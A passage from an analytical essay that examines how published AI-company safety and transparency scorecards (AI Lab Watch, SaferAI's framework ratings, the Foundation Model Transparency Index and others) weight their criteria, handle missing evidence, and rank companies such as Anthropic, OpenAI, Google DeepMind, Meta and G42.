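If the publisher doesn't rescale the scores, the weights have to change. Suppose the true differences between companies are as large on practice as on policy. The noisy practice scores will then be spread about twice as widely as the policy scores, and each point of difference in practice will mean less. The best weights become about 34% for practice and 66% for policy, although the two still have nearly equal influence on the total.

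Better evidence would help more than any change in weights. Raising the reliability of the practice score from 0.25 to 0.64 would raise its observed correlation from 0.30 to 0.48. Adding raters would help little if they all read the same thin public record, because they would all lack the same information. An auditor with inside access, as *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes, could see what the record leaves out.

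The formula assumes that errors are random, but errors about security may not be. A company with strong defences might say little about them to avoid helping attackers, while a young company might advertise every measure it takes. The published evidence could then make less secure companies look more secure, as Dan H suspected it did, and any positive weight would make the forecast worse. Nobody has estimated the true correlation or the reliability of a security indicator for AI companies, so the formula can show the direction of the trade-off but can't supply a weight.

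Outsiders can also check some possible predictors fairly easily, including much of a company's ownership and sources of revenue. A commenter called Linch pointed out that the site rated OpenAI and Anthropic as the least bad on their activities, although their position in the industry might give them worse incentives than a lab inside a large technology company has. Google DeepMind's staff, for instance, hold shares in Alphabet, so their pay depends less on AI alone. Linch offered the idea as a question, and it is unclear whether ownership and revenue predict how carefully a company behaves.

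### Three ways to handle weak evidence

A publisher who distrusts the evidence on an indicator can lower its weight, keep the weight but pull the scores towards an average, or leave both unchanged and publish a range. Each choice gives companies different incentives to disclose or withhold information.

Three hypothetical companies each score 60 on everything except security, which has a weight of 20%. One discloses evidence that earns it 80 for security, another's evidence earns it 20, and the third discloses nothing. The first two companies' security scores average 50.

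| Treatment of security | Discloses strong security | Discloses weak security | Discloses nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 20%, silence scores 0 | 64 | 52 | 48 |
| Weight cut to 5%, silence scores 0 | 61 | 58 | 57 |
| Weight of 20%, scores pulled halfway to 50, silence scores 50 | 61 | 55 | 58 |
| Weight of 20%, range of 15 points either way, silence scores 0 to 100 | 61–67 | 49–55 | 48–68 |

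Lowering a criterion's weight limits the damage from a bad score, and Stein-Perlman's rule implies doing so for criteria that give little signal. The Environmental Performance Index, a ranking of countries by researchers at Yale and Columbia, has similarly given an indicator less weight than others in its category when its data are less reliable or less relevant. The researchers make that adjustment by judgement rather than by formula.

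The drawback of a lower weight is that companies gain less by proving their security is good. In the table, the company with strong security leads the silent one by 16 points at the full weight but by only 4 at the reduced weight. The reduction applies even to a company that opens its systems to inspectors and has excellent evidence. Over time, companies would have more reason to work on whatever outsiders can already see well.

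Pulling scores towards an average, which statisticians call shrinkage, keeps security important while reducing the influence of doubtful scores. It often makes forecasts more accurate, since the average is a sensible guess about a company when nothing else is known. But it can reward companies for not disclosing. The company with weak security gets 55 if it discloses and 58 if it doesn't. If companies like it stop disclosing, the average among those that still disclose rises, which increases the incentive to withhold information. A publisher can avoid this by pulling scores towards a low default instead, but that is unfair to companies that have good reasons for secrecy.

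A range most accurately shows what outsiders know. The silent company's range of 48 to 68 shows that it could be the best or the worst of the three. But readers who want a ranking will probably take the midpoint, which puts the silent company at 58 and the one that disclosed weak security at 52. Sorting companies by the bottom of their ranges would remove the silent company's advantage, because it would then come last with 48.

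Stein-Perlman scored companies on public information, so a practice unknown to outsiders could earn little credit. *Questions for labs* records that he asked companies for missing evidence, that only an Anthropic employee gave substantive corrections, and that he updated the site. He was right to use the corrections, but they probably made Anthropic's entry more accurate than its competitors'. They may also have made it more favourable, since employees have more reason to point out missing credit than undeserved credit.

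### Points for promises

Dan H objected that the 2024 version gave many points for voluntary commitments, which companies can easily break. But two days after bringing up Google's security, Dan H argued that the site gave OpenAI too little credit for a "hard commitment to safety". This was OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people.

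Stein-Perlman replied that the pledge covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Companies' use of computing power was growing exponentially, so that amount might be quite little by 2027. Dan H answered, citing inside information, that OpenAI employees outside the team had complained that it had too much computing power. Neither the pledge nor the complaints could show how much the team would receive in later years. OpenAI disbanded the team later that month, and another reader asked whether the company's alignment program score should now go to zero.

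In *AI companies commitments*, Stein-Perlman argued that when a company identifies a good action, it should announce that it is taking that action and, where relevant, demonstrate it. Announcements draw attention to good practice and make the company more likely to follow through. That is a fair reason to give promises some weight, but there is a stronger case for giving demonstrations more weight.

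One commenter wanted to give companies no credit for stated intentions on security, and could think of no fully convincing demonstration of it. The closest was a server running the company's models that well-funded professional hackers had been hired to break into and had failed. That result would be strong evidence about part of a company's security and much harder to copy than a promise, and outsiders could check it if the testers published their results.

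### What a score of 37% means

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds asked why it then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman answered that they were much better than nothing and conveyed real information that more conservative alternatives would not. One of the site's designers added that the table helped readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose, usually where the companies' scores differed most.

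Another commenter, Anders Lindström, called it silly to base percentages on guesswork and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Nobody in the thread answered. In July 2025 OpenAI scored 37% for boosting safety research, meaning it had earned 37% of the points Stein-Perlman made available in that category. With a different list of criteria, the same research could have earned 25% or 60%. The score is useful for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, which got 68% on the same list, but it doesn't measure how close OpenAI was to doing enough.

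Single percentage points are much less informative. Microsoft and xAI both had 3% overall, Microsoft mainly for its safety research and xAI mainly for sharing information about risks. Moving a few points of weight between those two categories would give the companies different scores, and Stein-Perlman's rule is not precise enough to set weights to within a few points. Readers could test such changes themselves, because Stein-Perlman posted a spreadsheet of the scores in 2024 after a reader asked for a way to experiment with the weights. Some of its totals were one point higher than those on the site, which he said was probably because the site rounded down.

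## SaferAI's ratings: 65 criteria with published weights

SaferAI, a French non-profit that specialises in risk management, gives each of its 65 criteria a fixed weight and publishes the weights, the scores and its reasoning for the scores. Anyone can therefore redo its calculations, some of which contain errors. This isn't possible for the AI Safety Index.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated twelve companies for SaferAI in December 2025 and revised the results in 2026. They read only the companies' frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which each company describes how it will keep catastrophic risks from its most advanced models acceptably low. The revision still rates the frameworks as they stood in October 2025, but some scores changed. Anthropic's, for example, fell from 35% to 34%.

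| | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | Best score on every criterion | Median of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 17% | 23% | 22% | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 18% | 27% | 21% | 39% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 24% | 20% | 27% | 54% | 21% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 15% | 12% | 75% | 20% |
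| Overall | 34% | 33% | 24% | 21% | 20% | 54% | 18% |

G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi. The companies below these five are Microsoft and Amazon (18%), xAI and NVIDIA (16%), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The "best score" column shows what a company would score if it copied the best-scoring practice on each criterion.

### From a sentence in a document to a score

Raters give each criterion one of seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%, one that covers it moderately well but with important gaps gets 50%, and an exemplary one gets 100%. The scores are closer together near 0% and 100% because, SaferAI says, telling nothing from almost nothing takes more precision. A firm commitment ("we will") scores higher than a tentative one ("we may consider").

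The four dimensions carry 25% each. Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for, and risk analysis covers how much risk it will accept and what measurements would show that it had reached the limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who makes decisions about risk and who checks them. Each dimension divides into groups, and some groups divide again, so calculating a criterion's overall weight can mean multiplying as many as five percentages. For example, SaferAI wants companies to state the most risk they will accept as a probability multiplied by a severity. That criterion's weight is 25% × 35% × 80% × 33%, or 2.3% of the total. All twelve companies score zero on it, so it lowers every total but doesn't distinguish between the companies.

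The criteria's overall weights vary more than the percentages at each level suggest. Covering the main risks in the research literature and justifying any omissions are each worth 5% of the overall score. A promise to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference is worth 0.19%, and no company makes that promise.

Two groups of criteria use a maximum instead of an average. A company can show that its security is adequate by describing its measures precisely and proving that they suffice, or by having outsiders verify them, and it gets whichever score is higher:

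security score = max(0.6 × description + 0.4 × proof, outside verification)

Amazon scores 90% for description and 50% for proof, so its security score is 74%, although it gets 0% for outside verification. The same rule applies to safeguards against misuse. It allows a small company that can't test its own defences properly to earn full marks by bringing in someone who can. So far, outside verification has not raised either score for any of the twelve companies. The rule also removes a reason to have both, since Amazon would gain nothing from outside verification unless its score for that was above 74%.

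### What SaferAI says about its weights

Stelling and colleagues set each weight "based on our assessment of its importance for effective risk management", but their methodology gives no reason for any particular weight. They wrote more than 100,000 words explaining the scores and suggesting improvements. A company that thinks it deserved 50% instead of 25% can therefore respond to their reasoning, but one that thinks audit should count for less has no reasoning to respond to.

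The authors explain their choice of criteria better than their weights. They took the criteria from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Three of the four also helped write that framework. Practice in those industries is a decent reason to ask whether an AI company has internal auditors, but it doesn't show that audit should count twice as much as culture.

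SaferAI has also changed its position on the importance of risk analysis without explaining why. Its first ratings, in 2024, used a scale from 0 to 5 and had three dimensions. The post announcing them, *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, called risk tolerance and analysis the "most important part". In the later ratings, risk analysis has a weight of 25%, the same as each of the other dimensions.

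The first edition left out governance. SaferAI explained that governance affects performance on everything else, so including it might count the same thing twice. The later study gives governance a quarter of the total, and its methodology does not discuss this problem. Some double counting seems to occur. When xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, the change lowered its scores on three criteria in two dimensions.

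Seven criteria across three dimensions reward some form of outside scrutiny, from checking a company's risk models to auditing whether it follows its framework. Together they make up 10.5% of the total, not counting two places where outside verification can replace a company's own evidence, while setting a risk tolerance makes up 8.75%. Someone who thinks companies shouldn't assess themselves might well choose those weights, but SaferAI never states that outside scrutiny counts for more than risk tolerance, so readers have to add up the weights to find out.

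### Risk governance under other weights

Risk governance has 20 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Weight within governance | Criteria | Overall weight of each criterion | Anthropic | G42 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 4 | 1.6% | 44% | 54% | 28% |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 6 | 0.8% | 39% | 25% | 48% |
| Audit | 20% | 2 | 2.5% | 50% | 58% | 25% |
| Oversight | 20% | 2 | 2.5% | 50% | 0% | 45% |
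| Culture | 10% | 3 | 0.8% | 63% | 47% | 20% |
| Transparency | 5% | 3 | 0.4% | 72% | 72% | 53% |
| Governance score, published weights | | | | 49% | 38% | 35% |
| Governance score, six equal groups | | | | 53% | 42% | 37% |

Internal audit has an overall weight of 25% × 20% × 50%, or 2.5%. Tone from the top, meaning whether the company's leaders are visibly committed to managing risk, has 25% × 10% × 33%, or about 0.8%. Having an executive risk officer also counts for 0.8%. Audit and advice each get 20% of governance, but audit's share is split between two criteria and advice's among six. SaferAI may believe that internal auditors matter three times as much as a risk officer, or the difference may just result from how it grouped the criteria.

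There is a good case for giving tone from the top a low weight, though SaferAI doesn't make this argument. The evidence for this criterion is what a company's framework says about its own seriousness. xAI got 50% partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security", which any company could write. This reasoning applies less well to speaking up, because that criterion covers whistleblowing procedures that a later reader could check. SaferAI gives speaking up 3.3% of the governance score, far below the 75% that whistleblowing would get in the AI Safety Index under equal weights.

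Weighting the six groups equally raises all three companies' governance scores, because it moves weight to culture and transparency. The companies stay in the same order, and G42's lead over OpenAI grows from 3 points to 6. The overall scores of Anthropic and G42 would each rise by about a point, and OpenAI's by a third of a point.

A different change to the weights does reverse the order. G42 scores zero on oversight, which covers board committees and other bodies above management, and OpenAI scores 45%. Raising oversight from 20% to about 25% of governance, and shrinking the other groups in proportion, brings the two companies level. With any more weight on oversight, OpenAI would rank second, ahead of G42.

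The dimension weights also affect which company ranks first. OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic on identifying and analysing risks, while Anthropic's largest advantage is in governance. If governance counted for somewhat less than 20% of the total and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would rank first.

The imaginary company with every best practice also gets its highest score in governance, 75%, compared with 39% in risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the two areas have different problems. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so AI companies could adopt them now. But perhaps nobody yet knows how to set a measurable risk tolerance for an AI model.

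That is plausible, but the scoring may have contributed to the difference. One researcher did the initial scoring for governance and another did it for the other three dimensions. Two more then checked that scores were consistent between companies, but this would not necessarily reveal that one rater was more generous than the other. The study does not report how often raters disagreed before they settled on final scores. The imaginary company also gets the highest of twelve scores on every criterion, so overly generous scores will tend to raise its total. The 54% total therefore probably slightly overestimates what companies could reach by copying one another.

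### Reading only the frameworks

SaferAI's 2024 ratings drew on everything companies had published, including research papers and system cards (reports on how a company tested a particular model). Stelling and colleagues narrowed this to the frameworks for three reasons. A framework is a formal and continuing commitment, whereas a paper may describe something the company did once. Large companies could score too high because they publish far more than small ones. And system cards differ so much in detail, even within one company, that raters can't score them consistently. Stelling and colleagues say they chose rigour over scope.

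One drawback is that Anthropic gets no credit for the work it described in 2022 on open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. Its framework doesn't commit to the practice, so the company scores 0% for identifying unknown risks, a group of criteria worth 5% of the total. The raters could not tell whether the 2022 work had continued, so to credit it they would have had to guess, and do the same for every company with a long list of publications.

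Rating one type of document helps with universality, since every company faces the same test. But the study covers only companies that published a framework. Six others, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), made the same promise in Seoul and had not published one. They have no score, while Cohere, which kept its promise, comes last with 8%. A company could therefore avoid a bad rating by publishing nothing. Listing the six at 0%, or in a separate row marked "promised, not published", would have fixed this.

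SaferAI warns that the documents may not match what companies do. The ratings will underrate a careful company with a thin framework and overrate one that writes good promises and ignores them. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the model card its framework called for. The criteria also check whether a process exists, not whether it is any good. A company could earn a high score for clearly defining a danger threshold that is too high to catch anything.

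Stelling and colleagues reply that their criteria cover practices companies ought to make public, so a low score is still a finding about the framework. That seems right, but people tend to read the results more broadly. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), reporting on SaferAI's July 2025 edition, described AI companies as "nowhere near having strong risk management practices". The ratings support that claim about the companies' documents. To draw conclusions about safety, Stelling and colleagues have to assume that better frameworks go with lower risk, as they acknowledge. They propose comparing commitments with documented practice as future work.

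Scores based on documents can also go out of date as soon as a company changes those documents. Anthropic (2026) replaced its framework on 24 February 2026, and Stelling and colleagues note that the new version removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally. A policy for pausing is worth 3.25% of the total, and Anthropic's old framework scored 50% on it. A zero would lower the company's total by 1.6 points, more than its lead over OpenAI. Other changes in the new version might offset that loss, but the revised study does not score the new version.

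### Meta ahead of Google DeepMind

AI Lab Watch, whose weights combined importance and available evidence, scored Google DeepMind about 15 points above Meta. SaferAI scores Meta one point above Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each scorecard measures. Both publish their weights, so readers can check this explanation.

Differences in weights can't explain much of the disagreement between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch over Google DeepMind and Meta. Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta in only one of SaferAI's four dimensions, risk treatment, by 27% to 20%. Even if that dimension made up the whole score, Google's lead would be 7 points, half its lead on AI Lab Watch. Google led in at least six of AI Lab Watch's seven categories, so moving weight among those six would not have put Meta ahead.

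Differences in scope explain most of the gap. About three quarters of Google's total on AI Lab Watch came from two categories, risk assessment and boosting safety research. Much of the evidence for them consists of test results and research papers, which SaferAI does not read. The AI Safety Index offers a second check because its reviewers grade safety frameworks, the kind of document SaferAI reads, separately from everything else. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind 2.01 overall and Meta 1.32, but their grades for safety frameworks were much closer, at C and C-.

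Scope brings the two companies' scores close together, but Meta leads because of how SaferAI scores the wording of their frameworks. Meta describes how particular disasters could unfold and says it will stop development if its safeguards fail, while Google uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". SaferAI gives Meta 50% and Google 10% for their policies on pausing. That difference is worth 1.3 points overall, more than Meta's entire lead. Meta's commitment is weaker than its score might suggest, because it applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor's model could do the same damage, Meta's threshold might never be reached.

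Meta's lead over Google DeepMind is also smaller than it looks. Several companies' group scores do not match the sums of their criterion scores under SaferAI's published weights. On indicators for judging when a model has become dangerous, Meta scores 50%, 0% and 25%, with weights of 45%, 45% and 10%. The weighted sum is 25%, but the table gives 33%. Naver gets 15% where the sum is 4.5%. Recalculating every group score from the individual criteria gives Meta about 20.8% overall and Google DeepMind about 20.4%. Raising only Google's pause policy score by one step, from 10% to 25%, would then put it ahead.

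Raters do change their minds by more than that. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) reprints SaferAI's scores from July 2025, when Meta got 33% for risk identification and Google DeepMind got 17%. The revised study gives them 23% and 22%. Google had rewritten its framework in the meantime, but the study mentions no change to Meta's. Most of Meta's fall came in risk modelling, the analysis of how a danger could lead to actual harm, where its score dropped from about 70%, as implied by the July figures, to 41%. Its score for risk analysis also fell, from 36% in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) to 27%. Meta's overall score hardly changed, because other scores rose.

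Changing the weights could also reverse the order. Google DeepMind would lead if risk treatment counted for about a third of the total instead of a quarter. Because the gap is so small, it is reasonable to conclude that the two frameworks are about equally good by SaferAI's standards, and that Google has done much more outside its framework than Meta has.

### A rater that helped write a framework

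SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The study discloses this in its footnotes and at the top of its analysis of G42. G42's press release credits SaferAI and METR with helping to shape the company's governance and risk mitigation strategies, and its website says it built the framework "in collaboration with" them.

G42 ranks third because of its governance score. It comes sixth on both risk identification and risk analysis, fifth on risk treatment and second on governance. Without governance, it would be fifth overall, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. But it would stay third with any governance weight above about 14%, if the other three dimensions shared the rest equally.

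Readers who suspect favouritism can check the scores because SaferAI quotes the passages it relied on. Two of the scores look generous. G42 gets 90% for external audit, the highest score, for promising annual audits of its compliance and saying it will seek outside advice on its assessments. Elsewhere, SaferAI marks the same advice down because G42 will seek it only "as deemed appropriate". Anthropic gets 75% for roughly annual reviews, and loses marks because they cover only whether it followed its procedures.

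The other is speaking up, where G42 gets 90% for anonymous reporting channels and a promise to deal with reports promptly. Microsoft gets 75%. It also offers anonymity, along with protection from retaliation, which isn't mentioned in the passages quoted from G42.

Cutting both of G42's scores to 75% would lower its overall score by half a point, and it leads Meta by about three points. The raters were also strict with G42 in places, giving it 0% for board oversight, and 25% for internal audit because checking compliance is different from checking whether safeguards work. The scoring may tilt slightly in G42's favor, but not enough to decide the ranking.

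Published reasoning does less to address the suspicion that SaferAI helped G42 write what SaferAI rewards. Advice from people who know the criteria should raise a framework's score even if every rater is fair. If the criteria identify good risk management, that advice improved G42's framework, which is what SaferAI wants its ratings to encourage. But if the criteria partly reflect SaferAI's own preferences about how documents are written, G42 got credit for matching those preferences, and quotations can't show which explanation is right. The authors raise a related doubt about companies behind the leading edge of AI, which may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

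The weights are open to the same suspicion, which is harder to answer because SaferAI gives no reasons for them. SaferAI's one good defence is that the July 2025 governance table on the Future of Life Institute's website has the same weights and does not include G42, so SaferAI did not adjust them when it ranked the twelve companies. The table does not show what SaferAI had in mind when it first chose them.

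Neither the AI Safety Index nor AI Lab Watch rates G42, so they can't serve as a check on SaferAI's rating. SaferAI could instead ask an outside group to score G42's framework, and two or three others for comparison, using the same checklist and without seeing SaferAI's scores.

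## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: equal weights for public disclosures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives all 100 of its indicators the same weight, whereas SaferAI's heaviest criteria count for about 26 times as much as its lightest. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT use the index to score companies on how much they tell the public about their foundation models, the general-purpose AI models that companies build into chatbots and many other products.

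Each indicator is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company discloses what its model cost to build. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gives one point for each yes and adds them up. Companies can earn 34 points for "upstream" matters (the data, labour and computing power that go into a model), 30 for the model itself and 36 for "downstream" matters, such as who uses the model and how the company handles misuse.

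IBM scored 95, the highest total in the index's history. Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), two startups that sell mainly to businesses, came next. Anthropic had 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18, while Midjourney and xAI had 14 each. (The paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 in some places, but only the higher figures fit its average of 40.69.)

### A topic's weight is its number of questions

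Because the index weights its indicators equally, topics with more indicators count for more of the score. Data acquisition, the largest topic, has 12 indicators and therefore 12% of the score. Compute has nine and release has eight. The smallest topic, "other resources", has two, on the model's cost and the company's organisation chart. If the index's 19 topics counted equally, each would have 5.3% of the score, which is less than half of data acquisition's current weight and more than double that of other resources.

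Data acquisition has so many indicators because the researchers ask follow-up questions about each kind of data. A company that doesn't disclose information about the data it pays people to create misses three points, one each for the sources, the instructions it gives workers, and their pay and protections. Wan and colleagues also matched their indicators to the European Union's template for public summaries of training data. These are sensible ways to write a questionnaire, but they don't justify counting data acquisition more than twice as much as risks, which has five indicators.

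Equal weighting can give the same topic very different shares of a total score. Whistleblower protection has one indicator in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so it counts for 1% of the total. In the AI Safety Index, whistleblowing would count for 12.5% of the overall grade if reviewers weighted every governance indicator equally.

The paper's results by topic allow a partial test of how much the choice of weights matters. They cover the 15 largest topics, which contain 89 of the 100 indicators. Amazon and Google each earn 35 of those 89 points. If the 15 topics count equally instead, Amazon leads Google by 42% to 40%, and no other companies change places. Anthropic's score rises the most, from 48% to 52%, because it gets full marks on some small topics, such as acceptable use, and only 25% on data acquisition. IBM would be very hard to move from first place under any weights, since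 it has the best score, or ties for it, on 13 of the 15 topics.

Equal weights don't give indicators equal influence, because an indicator on which every company scores the same can't affect the ranking. All 13 companies publish terms of use and a log of changes to their models, and none adequately discloses how much of its model's test material was already in the training data. Scores vary more on the upstream indicators than on the downstream ones, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points against 8.8, even though there are fewer upstream indicators. What a company discloses about its data and computing power therefore affects its rank slightly more than the number of indicators suggests.

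### Why the average rose and then fell

In 2023 the researchers scored companies on what they could find in public documents, and the average score was 37. In 2024 they kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports addressing them. Fourteen companies did so, and the average score rose to 58. Companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. Tech Policy Press' *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* noted that four or more developers supplied new information on 26 of the 100 indicators, especially on data labour and computing power.

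About half of the points for AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer came from the new information. Some of the new information was useful, such as several companies' statements that they did not use human labour to create training data, and the index deserves credit for prompting it. But much of the rise in scores came from asking companies questions they had never answered in public, so it is weak evidence that they would have become more open without being asked.

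The 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators. It kept nine unchanged, adapted 36 from old ones and added 55 new ones. The average score fell by 17 points to 41. In Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), members of the team ask readers to keep the "change in criteria in mind" but do not estimate its effect. The paper lists different indicators, companies, reporting methods and disclosures as possible causes, without saying how much of the fall each explains.

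The scores show how much of the fall came from rating different companies. The 2024 figures below are approximate because the paper does not give AI21 Labs' exact score for that year.

| | 2024 average | 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| Nine companies in both editions | about 55 | 49 |
| Companies in only one of the two editions | about 63 (five companies) | 22 (four companies) |
| All companies | 58 | 41 |

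Among the nine companies that stayed in the index, scores fell by only 5 to 6 points on average, about a third of the fall in the overall average. The rest of the fall came from replacing five fairly open companies with Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI.

Two of the nine, Anthropic and Mistral, also stopped preparing their own reports, so the researchers compiled them from public documents. The average score of the seven that prepared reports in both years fell by just 1 to 2 points, and these companies are better described as diverging than as becoming less transparent. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while Meta fell by 29 and OpenAI by 14.

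Even the change of 1 to 2 points reflects both changes in the indicators and changes in what companies did. Some indicators became stricter. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of its model's capabilities, such as "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Others became easier. For example, a company now has to disclose only its five largest data sources instead of all of them. The new list of indicators may have been harder or easier overall, and it may have suited some companies better than others.

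There is still good evidence that some companies disclosed less, regardless of how the points are added up. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data, and Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4.

The researchers could have measured the effect of the new indicators by scoring a few companies on both lists in 2025. If Google, for example, had earned 47 points on the old list and 41 on the new one, the change in indicators would have explained all of its six-point fall. Without that overlap, it is better to treat the 2025 average as the start of a new series than as the third point in the old one.

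Scores also depend on how much a company cooperates. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, shows that the share of companies agreeing to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%. The seven companies that submitted reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the other six. Part of this gap probably exists because less open companies are also less willing to write a report. But all 13 could respond to their draft scores, and this stage alone raised the average by nearly 10 points.

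### Open and closed models on one list

Five of the 13 companies let anyone download the weights of their flagship model, and they scored 50 on average, compared with 35 for the other eight. Much of that lead comes from IBM, since the other four open developers average 39. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, probably the best-known open developers, all scored 32 or lower.

Open and closed developers tend to earn their points in different domains. DeepSeek earned about a third of the 34 upstream points, while Anthropic earned 3. DeepSeek got nothing for usage data, impact or monitoring after release, where Anthropic did much better. DeepSeek would overtake Anthropic only if upstream counted for nearly 60% of the total instead of 34%. The weight given to each domain therefore affects how the two business models score, even though every developer answers the same 100 questions.

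Open developers may not know the answers to some of those questions. Once people can run a model on their own computers, its developer can't count all the users or say which countries they live in. Tech Policy Press wrote that open developers disclosed less about downstream impact in 2024 because they have less control over how people use their models. Closed developers face a similar problem if they rent computing power and the cloud provider doesn't tell them how much energy they used.

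In the 2025 edition, a company that lacks the information can earn the point by saying so and naming whoever has it. If a contract forbids disclosure, the company can usually earn the point by explaining that clearly. This is fairer than a zero, and the public learns whom to ask next. But a company could earn the energy use point either by publishing a figure or by naming its cloud provider. Writer scored 100% on usage data, although Wan and colleagues found that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its model.

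The rule probably also favours companies that submit reports. A company has little reason to announce that it doesn't know its energy use unless someone asks, so researchers searching public documents will rarely find such a statement.

Other indicators fit some companies poorly. One measures whether users can see the intermediate text that a model generates before its answer, which has no obvious meaning for Midjourney's image generator. Another covers coordination with governments after release. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese companies may work with their government in other ways, and that some of the index's concepts may be American or Western.

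Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023), in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, raised the more basic objection that the first edition measured how well a company had documented a commercial product rather than how transparent the company was. The 2025 edition partly addresses this objection by asking for training code and enough detail to reproduce the training data. But releasing the model's weights, which lets outsiders study the model directly, still earns one point, the same as publishing terms of use.

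### Thirty indicators, two possible sets of weights

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* took its method from the first edition of the index. It divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with two to seven per commitment. The overall score is the share of all 30 indicators that a company meets, so OpenAI's 83.3% means it met 25.

Under this rule, each indicator makes up 1/30 (3.3%) of the overall score, so a commitment's weight depends on how many indicators it has. The study could instead have scored each commitment separately and averaged the eight results, giving each commitment a weight of 12.5%.

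| Commitment | Indicators | Commitment's weight, all 30 averaged | Indicator's weight, all 30 averaged | Indicator's weight, eight commitments averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | 7 | 23.3% | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 13.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Model-weight security | 3 | 10.0% | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Third-party reporting | 2 | 6.7% | 3.3% | 6.3% |

Both rules could be called equal weighting, but they can rank companies differently. Suppose one company meets only the seven indicators on public reporting, and another meets only the five on security and third-party reporting. Weighting all 30 indicators equally gives the first company 23% and the second 17%, while weighting the eight commitments equally gives the first 12.5% and the second 25%.

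The five indicators OpenAI missed were spread over four commitments, and averaging by commitment would raise its score only from 83.3% to 85%.

The researchers took the text of each indicator from the commitments, which kept their own preferences largely out of the indicators but made the weights depend on the wording of a White House document. Public reporting has seven indicators because the drafters spelled out what companies should report. The drafters presumably did not intend public reporting to count for more than three times as much as encouraging outsiders to report flaws.

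The study also had to score companies on commitments that did not apply to them. Half of the 16 companies made no audio or image models, so they had nothing to watermark, but the researchers gave them the watermarking points anyway. A company that received credit for 11 of the 30 indicators, including four for watermarking, would score 37%. Excluding those four would lower its score to 7 of 26, or 27%.

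For everything else, a lack of public evidence scored zero, whether the researchers found a document that fell short or found nothing at all. This rule produced the very low average for model-weight security. (The study gives that average as both 17% and 22.9%. The second figure can't be right, because only five companies scored anything and none got full marks, which limits the average to 21%.)

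A year later, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of their 13 companies disclosed measures against the theft of model weights. They credit this partly to new disclosures that the index prompted. This fits the suspicion that some companies that scored zero earlier had such measures but hadn't disclosed them, though the two groups of companies and the two standards differ.

### What an unknown does to a score

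In *Measuring What Matters*, Mushkani (2025) tries to distinguish a lack of public information from bad practice. His AI Pluralism Index rates how much the people affected by an AI system can influence its aims, data, safeguards and use. It gives equal weight to participation, inclusion, transparency and accountability. It credits only practices with public evidence, such as a dated policy, advisory board minutes or an audit report, and gives no credit for private assurances or general statements of principle.

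When the evidence doesn't settle an indicator, coders mark it "unknown". Mushkani then calculates the score in two main ways. The "evidence" score counts each unknown as zero. The "known-only" score leaves unknowns out and averages the rest. He also calculates an upper limit, in which every unknown counts as one. Coverage is the share of indicators that are known, so within a dimension:

evidence score = coverage × known-only score

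upper limit = evidence score + (1 − coverage)

OpenAI had the highest known-only score in the pilot, 0.32 out of 1, with evidence on about 40% of the indicators. Anthropic scored 0.20, with evidence on about 28%. The other figures below are estimates based on the assumption that each company's coverage was the same in all four dimensions.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowns left out (known-only) | 0.32 | 0.20 |
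| Unknowns count as 0 (evidence) | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Unknowns count as 1 (upper limit) | 0.73 | 0.78 |

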